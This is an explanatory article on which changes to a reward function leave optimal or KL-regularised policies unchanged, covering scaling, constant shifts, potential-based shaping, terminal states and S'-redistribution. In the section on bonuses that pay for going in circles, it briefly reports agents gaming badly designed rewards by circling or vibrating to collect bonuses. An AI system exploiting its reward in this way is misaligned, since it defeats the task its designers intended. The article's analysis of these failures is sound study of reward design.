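# Which changes to a reward function leave the aligned policy unchanged

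## Reward functions, policies and what counts as "unchanged"

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to act by scoring what it does. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores, and the policy is the rule by which the program picks its actions. Many different reward functions lead to exactly the same policy, but two that look nearly identical can lead to different ones.

Developers change reward functions all the time. They rescale a score, cap it, add a bonus for partial progress, or replace a hand-written rule with a reward model, usually a neural network trained on data to score outputs. Some of these changes don't affect the result. Doubling every reward makes no difference in textbook reinforcement learning, but it does in the form developers commonly use to fine-tune language models. To tell which changes make no difference, we need to specify exactly what training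 maximises and decide what "no difference" means, which can reasonably be defined in several ways.

### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state s' after action a in state s. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that sequence is its discounted total:

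G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return over the randomness in the environment and in the policy. The value V(s) is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in s.

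A robot is at a junction where turning left ends the job at once, with a reward of 1. Turning right gives no reward but leads to a second room, where the only available action gives a reward of 3 and ends the job. With γ = 0.9, turning right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, the junction has a value of 1.85, so turning right has an advantage of +0.85 and turning left −0.85. A policy that turns right with probability p has expected return 1 + 1.7p, so the best policy always turns right.

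If we lower γ to 0.3, turning right is worth only 0.9 and the best policy turns left, even though the reward function is the same. The behaviour that a reward function favours depends on the discount and the transitions, so any claim that a change is harmless must either be limited to a specified environment or hold for all of them.

### Two ways to describe a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to treat this as a decision problem.

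One way is to treat the whole response y as a single action, chosen in reply to a prompt x. This is called a contextual bandit, and it needs no transition probabilities because there are no later states. The other way is to treat each token as an action. The state is then the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each new token is added to the end deterministically. In the usual set-up, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes, every token earns zero reward except the end-of-sequence token, which earns the score r(x, y) of the finished response.

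The discount γ in this setting is normally 1, as in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Some training code uses a γ slightly below 1 in the formula that estimates advantages, to reduce noise on long responses, but leaves the final reward undiscounted.

With γ = 1, the two descriptions give every policy the same expected reward, because the rewards along a response add up to r(x, y) and the probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities. The token-level description leaves more room for editing, since a developer can add, remove or shift reward at each intermediate state, while the bandit description has only the prompt and the finished response. Rafailov and colleagues point to an odd mixture in common practice, where developers fit the reward as if the problem were a bandit and then optimise it token by token.

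Much of the theory of reward functions assumes a discount strictly below 1 and a process that runs forever. Text generation has no discount (γ = 1), and its reward sums stay finite because each response ends. A theorem from the discounted setting therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to a language model. Rafailov and colleagues did this for one result by proving again that reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level MDP.

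### The fine-tuning objective

Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that already writes good text, the reference policy π_ref, and developers want to raise the reward without moving too far from it. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt x it is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the two policies agree on every response and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. The average runs over responses from the policy in training, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, use the customary name "reverse" KL for this direction. If π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces, the divergence is infinite. Neural networks seldom assign an exact zero, though Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that the probability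 of a whole response can still be astronomically small.

The objective is then to choose π so as to maximise

E_x [ E_{y∼π} r(x, y) − β KL(π || π_ref) ].

The positive number β sets how strongly drift is penalised, so a larger β permits less of it. The policy that attains the maximum is called the aligned policy, whether or not its behaviour is good. According to Zhao, the penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it limits how much training can exploit that model's errors.

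Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) report in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that some recent methods omit the penalty to allow larger shifts. They add that without it the optimal policy is degenerate, meaning it puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses.

The KL term also splits into one piece per token, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. In practice, the penalty therefore acts as a small reward at every step, even though the score arrives only at the end. The objective also splits over prompts, so if a policy could take any form, we could optimize it separately for each prompt. A real network is more constrained because it shares its weights across prompts, but the exact results describe the unconstrained case.

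### One prompt, three responses

The running example therefore needs only one prompt, with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy produces them with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their rewards are r = (0, 1, 2), and β = 1. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always answers C, and this is true for any rewards that give C the highest value.

With the penalty, always answering C is a poor choice. The table compares three policies, first with the original rewards and then with all rewards doubled.

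| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective | Objective, rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.275 | 1.025 | 2.325 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | 2 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 2.391 |

Under the original rewards, always answering C does worse than leaving the model unchanged, and the mixed policy in the middle row beats both. Doubling the rewards puts "always C" ahead of the mixed policy, even though C is the highest-reward response both before and after the doubling.

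### Four things a change can preserve

The weakest requirement on a change is that it preserve the set of optimal policies when there is no penalty. Definitions of "optimal" vary a little. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy optimal only if it takes the best actions in every state, including states it never visits. This is stricter than maximising the expected return J. For example, suppose the robot's second room has a button that ends the job and gives no reward, and γ is 0.3. A policy that turns left, but would press the button if it ever reached that room, still maximises J but is not optimal by the stricter definition.

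A stronger requirement is to preserve the policy ordering, the ranking of all policies by expected return. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue that this matters in practice because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. The ordering includes policies that randomise, so it can change even when the ranking of individual responses doesn't. Under r = (0, 1, 2), a policy that answers A half the time and C half the time ties with one that always answers B, since both earn 1 on average. Raising the reward of B to 1.5 breaks this tie, although the three responses keep their ranks.

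For a fine-tuned language model, "unchanged" naturally means that the aligned policy stays the same, and this depends on the gaps between rewards. At the aligned policy, moving a tiny amount of probability from B to C brings no net gain, because the extra reward equals the extra penalty. The extra reward depends on the gap between r(C) and r(B), while the penalty depends only on the policies and β. If an edit changes the gap, the two are no longer equal, so the aligned policy changes. Adding 5 to all three rewards keeps every gap the same, so the aligned policy doesn't change.

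| New rewards for A, B, C | Optimal policy without penalty | Policy ordering | Aligned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | same | same | same |
| 0, 2, 4 | same | same | different |
| 0, 1.5, 2 | same | different | different |
| 1, 0, 2 | same | different | different |

Each of these objects has its own list of harmless changes. For the policy ordering in a fixed MDP the list is complete. According to a theorem restated in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), exactly three operations, alone or in combination, preserve it:

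- potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of states;
- S'-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action;
- multiplication by a positive constant.

The set of optimal policies stays the same under a wider range of changes than this. The range is narrower for a policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, an objective closely related to the KL objective. Skalse and colleagues proved that shaping and redistribution leave this policy unchanged, but multiplying the reward does not.

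Theorems about the maximum of an objective don't determine the policy that a real training run produces, because common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO only approximate the gradient of the objective, as Matrenok and colleagues point out. The KL term shows how far a run can depart from the formula. Training code estimates the divergence from samples because it can't sum over all possible responses. Shah and colleagues compared two standard estimators, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. Only one of the four combinations, the plain log-ratio in the reward, gave a gradient that was correct on average when the model trained on its own fresh samples. The same log-ratio in the loss contributes a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect on the policy at any value of β. When they trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with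 the log-ratio in the loss, training became unstable at β = 0.1 and at β = 1.

Changes to the objective that leave the optimum unchanged can still affect training. For example, training code routinely subtracts a baseline, such as the average score of other responses to the same prompt, before it computes an update. This does not move the optimum, but developers do it because it makes the updates less noisy, which matters when the training budget is finite.

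### Invariances as partitions

Skalse and colleagues put all these cases into one framework. In it, f stands for any computation on a reward function, such as finding its set of optimal policies. Two reward functions belong to the same class if f gives the same result for both. Every reward function belongs to exactly one class, so the classes form a partition. A change is harmless for f exactly when it keeps the reward function in the same class.

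In the three-response example, the aligned policy gives the finest partition of reward functions among the three objects in the table, since two reward functions share a class only if they differ by a constant. The policy ordering merges some of these classes because positive scaling also leaves it unchanged. The set of optimal policies merges them further, putting every reward function that gives C the strictly highest reward in one class.

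The framework also covers learning a reward function from data. Let f stand for the data source and g for the intended use. With unlimited data, a learner can find out which class of f the true reward function belongs to, but it cannot tell the members of that class apart. The data are sufficient if this remaining ambiguity makes no difference to the use:

whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), also g(R₁) = g(R₂).

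The data must distinguish between any two reward functions that would lead to different results in the intended use. Suppose the data show only that C ranks above B and B above A. This ranking is enough for a system that always gives the best response, but not for finding the aligned policy, because the rewards (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1.5, 2) for A, B and C both fit the ranking and have different aligned policies.

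If one can compute g from the output of f, then g inherits every invariance of f, since equal inputs give equal outputs. So when an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for a purpose, anything derived from it is too ambiguous as well. A second source of data can help. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two incomparable sources, where neither partition is finer than the other, always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone. For example, knowing only that C is best and knowing only that B beats A by 1 are incomparable.

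The rule assumes that the learner has the right model of how the data arose. It also applies to only one environment at a time. For example, suppose the reward in the second room rises from 3 to 4 for the original robot, which has no useless button. At γ = 0.9, the old and new reward functions are in the same class because the best policy turns right under both. At γ = 0.3, turning left is worth 1, while turning right is worth 0.9 under the old rewards and 1.2 under the new ones, so the same change switches the best choice from left to right.

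## Scaling, added constants and potential-based shaping

Raising the reward in the robot's second room left the best turn unchanged at one discount but changed it at another. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant, however, preserves the policy ordering in every environment. So does potential-based shaping, provided the developer treats the end of an episode correctly. But adding the same constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best when the policy influences how long an episode lasts.

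### Multiplying by a positive constant

Multiplying every reward R(s, a, s') by a constant k > 0 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A return is a discounted sum of rewards, so the expected return of every policy changes from J(π) to kJ(π). For the robot at γ = 0.9, doubling the rewards changes the expected return from 1 + 1.7p to 2 + 3.4p, which still increases with the probability p of turning right. The proof doesn't depend on the transitions or the discount, but it requires a positive k, because k = 0 makes all policies tie and a negative k reverses their ranking. Advantages are also multiplied by k, which matters when they are weighed against something else, such as a KL penalty.

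Expected utility theory allows the same changes to a utility function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on decision problems with several ranked objectives, restates the theory's central theorem, which von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The preferences satisfy four axioms of rationality exactly when some utility function u ranks the lotteries by expected utility. This function is unique up to a positive affine map, meaning that the functions representing the same preferences are exactly those of the form au + b with a > 0.

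A policy in a fixed environment is a lottery over whole sequences of states and actions, where the return is the utility. Replacing every return G with aG + b, where a > 0, therefore does not change the ordering of policies.

The constant b is added to the whole return, but a developer edits the reward for each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) studies these per-step rewards using preferences over distributions of histories. It sets the utility of the empty history to zero and defines the utility of any longer history as the reward of its first transition plus the discounted utility of the rest. If the preferences satisfy five axioms, such a reward exists and is unique up to a positive scale factor. Adding a constant to every reward can change the preferences, because the constant adds up to more over a long history than over a short one.

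The extra axioms are needed because the classical four don't imply that utility is a sum of rewards. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows that memoryless preferences give only a reward for each transition and a factor that multiplies the future return. A stronger condition yields the ordinary sum of rewards. An even stronger condition, meant for agents that care only about reaching goals, makes utility the difference between a function's values at two states. A developer can also safely add differences of this form to a reward.

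### The shaping theorem

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a learner may wander for a long time before it finds any. Developers therefore add bonuses for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which bonuses leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer starts from a potential function Φ, which gives a number to each state. The bonus for moving from s to s' is

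F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In potential-based shaping, the potential Φ acts like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward for climbing and loses it again on the way down. Φ can be any bounded function, even a very bad guess about which states are good.

To see why this works, take one sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

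The potential of s₁ appears twice, as +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket and −γΦ(s₁) in the next, so it cancels. The same happens to every state between the two ends. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping, and what remains is

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term for the last state disappears in either of two situations. If the process runs forever and γ is below 1, γ^T shrinks to zero. If the episode ends in a terminal state, the developer sets Φ to zero there. Either way the new return is

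G' = G − Φ(s₀).

Averaging over trajectories gives J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]. The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so the same amount is subtracted for every policy. This leaves the order of the policies unchanged, and therefore the set of optimal policies.

The same sum, started from state s with action a, gives the effect on the other quantities:

- Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)
- V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)
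- A'(s, a) = A(s, a)

The shift in Q depends on the state but not on the action, so it cancels when comparing actions in the same state. Klassen (2016), in slides on the theorem titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that these identities hold for every policy, not only the best one. A nearly optimal policy therefore falls short of the optimum by the same amount as before.

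The slides give another proof of the theorem, using the Bellman equation, in which the optimal Q(s, a) is the expected value of the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s') inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q − Φ as its solution.

In the robot example, suppose the junction has a potential of 4, the second room 10 and the end of the job 0, with γ = 0.9. The reward for turning left becomes 1 + 0 − 4 = −3. The reward for turning right becomes 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, and the reward for the action in the second room becomes 3 + 0 − 10 = −7, so the return from turning right is 5 − 0.9 × 7 = −1.3. Both returns are lower than the original 1 and 2.7 by 4, the junction's potential. The advantages for the robot that tosses a coin are therefore still −0.85 for left and +0.85 for right.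 The 9 added for entering the second room does not favor turning right, because the 10 subtracted one step later is discounted to 9 and cancels it.

The optimal values would make an ideal potential if a developer knew them. In this example, Φ would be 2.7 at the junction and 3 in the room. Turning left would then give a reward of −1.7, while turning right and finishing the job would each give 0. Each immediate reward would equal the action's advantage under the optimal policy, so the robot would no longer have to look ahead. In practice, developers use rough estimates, and their quality affects how fast the robot learns but not which policy is optimal.

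The theorem is consistent with the result that step rewards are unique up to scale, because it concerns only policy orderings, which compare ways of acting from the same starting states. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* requires the reward to reproduce preferences between all histories, including finite ones that stop in different places, and shaping changes some of those preferences.

### What the converse covers

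People often overstate the second half of the theorem. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the original wording. For fixed states, actions, discount and bonus F, if no Φ gives F the potential-based form, then there are a transition function and a reward function for which no optimal policy of the shaped problem is optimal in the original one.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a short proof for games with several players. With one player it needs three states. Let s₃ end the process, and use the bonuses for moving there to define a candidate potential, Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃). If F is not potential-based, this candidate must fail for some pair of states s₁ and s₂. Call the error Δ:

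Δ = F(s₁, s₂) − [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)].

We can now build an environment in which the agent starts in s₁ and can go to s₃ either directly or through s₂. The direct move has a reward of Δ/2, and every other move has a reward of zero.

| Route from s₁ | Original return | Return with F added |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to s₃ | Δ/2 | Δ/2 + F(s₁, s₃) |
| Through s₂ | 0 | Δ + F(s₁, s₃) |

If Δ is positive, the bonus changes the better route from the direct one to the detour. If Δ is negative, it does the reverse. For instance, let the bonus be 1 for moving from s₁ to s₂ and 0 for everything else, so that Δ = 1. The direct route has a return of 0.5 with or without the bonus, while the bonus raises the detour's return from 0 to 1.

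This proof constructs an environment to suit each bonus that is not potential-based, so it doesn't show that such a bonus changes the optimal policy in every environment. For example, an extra 0.5 for turning left is not potential-based, but at γ = 0.9 the robot would still turn right, because its return would be 2.7 for turning right and 1.5 for turning left. The converse means that, for a developer who knows nothing about the dynamics, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

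The result also covers only added terms that the developer chooses without knowing the original reward. It therefore doesn't cover doubling a reward R, because the added term is R itself. Ng and colleagues list positive scaling separately, as a change already familiar from utility theory.

Knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, may not give a developer more terms to choose from. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that in this case, if the agent has different actions available for reaching different next states, bounded potential shaping is still the only added term that preserves the optimal policies for every reward function. A developer who knows the probabilities has more options, because a bonus can then vary between next states as long as its average matches that of a potential shaping term.

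### Adding a constant to every step

Textbooks often treat adding a constant as harmless in the same breath as scaling. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, states the converse for discounted MDPs "up to the standard positive affine transformation of reward". In a discounted process that never ends this is right, and the shaping theorem explains why. Give every state the same potential φ. The bonus at each step is γφ − φ = −(1 − γ)φ, and to make this equal c we need

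φ = −c / (1 − γ).

Adding c to every step is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential φ = −c/(1 − γ), and it raises every return by c/(1 − γ). In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out this equivalence and that it fails when episodes terminate. Terminal states must have a potential of zero, so the last step of an episode should receive −φ, or c/(1 − γ), instead of c. They add that earlier work on constant reward shifts overlooked this, and that adding the same constant to all rewards can therefore change the optimal policy in tasks with terminal states.

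Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 can either finish now, which gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode, or loop, which gives a reward of 0 and brings it back to the same choice. Its return is 5 if it finishes at once and 0 if it loops forever.

| Change to the reward | Finish now | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 |
| Add 1 to every step | 6 | 10 |
| Shaping with Φ = −10, and Φ = 0 at the end | 15 | 10 |

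Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises the return from finishing by 1 and the return from looping by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so looping becomes the best choice. Correct shaping also adds 1 to each turn of the loop, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, but it adds 10 to the finishing step. Both returns rise by 10, so finishing remains the best choice. In effect, the finishing step adds all at once the extra return that looping forever would have added.

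Any constant c above 5/9 is enough to cause the flip, because finishing now is worth 5 + c and looping forever is worth 10c. A negative constant can instead make the robot finish too early. If the developer subtracts 2 from the reward at every step, hoping to make the robot hurry, turning left is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and turning right is worth 2.7 − 2 − 1.8 = −1.1, so the robot now takes the small reward because it ends the job sooner.

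Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of an n-step episode by c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ). If all episodes have the same length, or if their lengths vary but don't depend on the agent's actions, the constant doesn't affect the choice of policy, even in tasks with terminal states. It can affect that choice when the agent's actions change how long the episode lasts.

When γ = 1, the formula for φ divides by zero, because every constant potential gives a bonus of zero. Adding c to the reward at each step then raises the return of an n-step episode by cn. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1. Adding 1 to the score of each finished response doesn't change the optimal policy, but adding 1 for each token rewards longer responses.

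### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

In the best-known failure of shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. In another well-known case, a soccer robot that earned reward for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

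Klassen reduces the bicycle to a line of four positions before a goal. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discount. The developer then adds a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal. Going forward one place and back now earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that shuttles between two positions for long enough will earn more than one that goes to the goal. The bonus becomes potential-based shaping if the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Forward moves still earn the extra 3, but backward moves now lose an extra 3, so going forward and back earns −2, as it did before the bonus.

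The same thing happens when a language model writes the reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Haiku write reward functions for small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, one of these worlds, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. The agent collected a lot of reward by walking in circles and solved the task about 5% of the time.

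This is close to the mistake of adding a constant. With the discount of 0.99 used in these runs, a bonus of 2 for the action that ended the episode and 0.02 for every other action, of any kind, would have been shaping with Φ = −2 and could not have made circling worthwhile. The actual bonus rewarded the agent for staying alive and moving.

Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards carry no guarantee, and their results were uneven. Over ten training runs on DoorKey-8×8, reward functions written in one attempt raised average success from 2.3% to 58.3%, with very large differences between runs. On a task that requires the agent to get past lava, they lowered it from 64.4% to 38.2%. With bonuses that people designed and tuned by hand, the agent solved DoorKey-8×8 every time. So a bonus without the guarantee can work very well, but its form doesn't protect against a loop that the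 author overlooked.

With a discount, an agent can collect potential-based bonuses by going around a cycle, although shaping is sometimes said to prevent this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that individual steps in a loop can earn positive bonuses repeatedly. The looping agent in the worked example earned 1 on every turn. The protection shaping does give is that looping could not raise the agent's return, compared with finishing, by more than the original rewards allowed.

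The guarantee also depends on using the right discount inside the bonus. If a developer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s') − Φ(s), an agent can move to a high-potential state and stay there without penalty. This can happen to the earlier agent, which can finish for 5 or loop for 0, if its state has a potential of 10 and the end has a potential of 0. Without γ, looping earns 10 − 10 = 0 each time, while finishing earns 5 − 10 = −5, so the agent prefers to loop forever. With γ = 0.9, each loop earns 9 − 10 = −1, so looping forever is worth −10, and finishing at −5 is better by the original margin of 5.

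### Where an episode stops

When an episode ends at step T, the intermediate potentials cancel, but γ^T Φ(s_T) remains unless the final state's potential is set to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the agent should go to the second goal. With shaping, the first goal is worth 1000γ and the second is worth 100 + 10γ, which is 900 and 109 at γ = 0.9. The agent goes to the wrong goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

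The remedy is to set Φ to zero wherever a run stops, even if a time limit cuts it off mid-task in a state not normally considered terminal. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it and continue. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping bonus on the last step, but he explains that this doesn't work because it leaves behind the potential of the second-to-last state, and that state also depends on what the agent did.

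As an exception, all goals may share the same nonzero potential in tasks without a discount where every run reaches a goal. Grześ derives this by treating a policy as a flow through the states. Whatever flows into an ordinary state flows out again, so its potential cancels. Exactly one unit flows into the goals, so a shared potential C adds C to the expected return of every policy. This is why the shaping in Klassen's bicycle example leaves the optimal policy unchanged even though the slides give the goal a potential of 9. The exception doesn't hold with a discount below 1, because the shared potential then adds γ^T C to the return of a run that ends at step T, and if C is positive, this is larger for shorter runs.

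The leftover potential matters less in longer episodes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of navigation with a limited view, bounds it for episodes that stop after 324 steps. The study uses a discount of 0.99, so γ^324 is about 0.04 and at most 4% of the largest potential remains. If episodes stopped after 20 steps, the bound would be 82%.

As the same paper describes, setting the terminal potential to zero gives an episode that ends in lava and one that ends at the goal the same discounted total of shaping bonuses, −Φ(s₀). Only the original reward distinguishes them, as the theorem requires. However, the bonus for the step into lava can be larger than the bonus for walking forward, which may mislead a learner early in training.

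Language models are normally trained without a discount, so any potential left at the end of a response counts in full. If Φ is zero at the end of every response, including those that hit the length limit, shaping changes the total reward of each response to a prompt x by −Φ(x), a shift that depends only on the prompt. Otherwise, the final potential is added to the response's reward, and the developer is training on a different reward.

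In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) set the potential of terminal states to zero. For all other states, they used a learned score as the potential. A model that reads images and text compared pairs of pictures of a simulated robot arm and judged which one was closer to completing a task. A neural network learned the score from these judgements, and the score was mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9. For comparison, they instead added the learned score directly to the task reward, which is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

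Both methods sped up learning on two of the five tasks in the main comparison. On the other three, the direct bonus interfered with learning, while the shaped version still did better than the task reward alone. The shaped version also did slightly better than the task reward alone on two further tasks where the image model's judgements were no better than chance. Another experiment replaced the image model with a simulated judge that always gave the wrong answer, and over 20 runs the agent still learned to pursue the original reward. These results are averages over small numbers of runs, but they fit the theorem, because bad judgements slowed learning without changing the goal.

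### Potentials that change during training

The potential in that experiment changed whenever the network learned from new comparisons. The original theorem assumes a fixed Φ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it by attaching a time to each potential:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. The potential that one step adds for a state is then the same number that the next step subtracts, so the sum telescopes as before and the return moves by −Φ(s₀, t₀). Φ never has to settle down. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the point with potentials that were random and kept changing.

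If a state's potential changes between the agent's arrival and departure, and the program subtracts the new value, it no longer cancels the value added on arrival. Müller and Kudenko avoid a related problem by recalculating the bonuses of all stored experience each time they retrain the potential, so that old and new steps use the same version of it.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model to split a task into subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current subgoal g. The score serves as a potential Φ(s, g), and the bonus is γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g). Hounwanou and colleagues conclude that wrong scores can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policies. This holds while the subgoal stays the same, but the cancellation can fail when the subgoal changes.

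When the subgoal changes from g to g', however, the terms don't cancel, because the last step under g adds γΦ(s', g) and the next step subtracts Φ(s', g'). For example, if the agent has just picked up a key, the model might score that state 1 for "pick up the key" and 0.2 for "open the door". The agent then keeps the difference of 0.8, discounted to the time of the switch. Since the agent's actions affect when subgoals change, this difference can affect which policy is best. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

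Their numerical check has a similar gap at the end of the episode. It uses three states, the last of them terminal, with γ = 0.9 and an optimal value of 0.9. For a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71. With a terminal potential of zero, the theorem gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The extra 0.81 is the γ²Φ term left by the nonzero terminal potential. The optimal policy did not change in this example because it already took the shortest route to the only terminal state.

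### Potentials that depend on actions

Developers sometimes want to recommend actions as well as states. A potential Φ(s, a) allows this, but the theorem no longer applies. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that ordinary shaping is safe because the shift in Q depends only on the state. With Φ(s, a), the shift also depends on the action. For example, if two actions are worth 5 and 4 and their potentials are 3 and 0, their shaped values are 2 and 4, so the worse action has the higher shaped value.

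The agent can correct for this by adding Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before choosing an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which surveys such methods, states that this correction is required for invariance. It also describes a 2015 method meant to turn any bonus into a potential-based one by letting the potential depend on state, action and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy, and proposed an alternative that shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training.

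### Several agents learning together

With more than one agent, there is usually no single best policy, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Lu and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, and that each player can have its own potential function. As with one agent, shaping lowers each player's values by an amount that depends only on the state, so no player gains a new reason to deviate. The converse also holds, by the three-state construction above.

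Preserving a game's set of equilibria does not guarantee the same outcome. A game may have several equilibria, and Devlin and Kudenko note that shaping can change which one a group of learners reaches. A developer who shapes a team's rewards may therefore get different behaviour even with a flawless potential function.

Potentials at terminal states again need care. Grześ considers a two-step game in which the agents share a payoff. If the first agent opens with one move, they receive 10 when their next choices match and −10 when they differ. If it opens with the other move, they receive 9 whatever happens next. No equilibrium leads to −10, since the first agent could always have taken the 9. But if the −10 state has a large enough potential, and that potential isn't set to zero when the game ends there, play that leads to −10 becomes an equilibrium.

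## The complete list of harmless changes in a known environment

Positive scaling and potential-based shaping preserve the ranking of policies in every environment. A developer who knows the transition probabilities can also safely move reward among the possible next states, as long as the expected reward for each state and action stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Many more changes are harmless if only the best policies have to stay the same, but a change that is harmless in one environment can be ruinous in another.

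### Moving reward between next states

S'-redistribution is any change that keeps the expected reward of every state and action. If P(s'|s, a) is the probability of reaching s' after action a in state s, the new reward R₂ must satisfy

Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) R₁(s, a, s').

Suppose a robot crosses a wet floor. It stays upright with probability 0.8 and slips with probability 0.2, and it receives a reward of 1 either way. The developer then changes the reward to 0 for staying upright and 5 for slipping. The expected reward is still 0.2 × 5 = 1, so every policy's expected return is unchanged. Rewarding the robot for slipping does no harm here because, once it has chosen to cross, it can't control whether it slips.

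The balance has to hold for each action separately. If the robot can also walk slowly and slip only 10% of the time, the same rewards give slow walking an expected value of 0.5, and the robot will rush instead. To keep the expected value of slow walking at 1, the developer would have to set a reward of about 0.56 for staying upright after a slow walk.

A change to the reward function leaves all Q-values unchanged exactly when it is a redistribution. Q(s, a) is the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so the Q-values determine the expected reward of each action but not how it is divided among the next states. Skalse and colleagues proved this for the Q-function of any policy, including the optimal one. Redistribution does change the rewards in single episodes. The robot on the wet floor used to earn 1 every time and now earns 0 or 5, which makes learning noisier.

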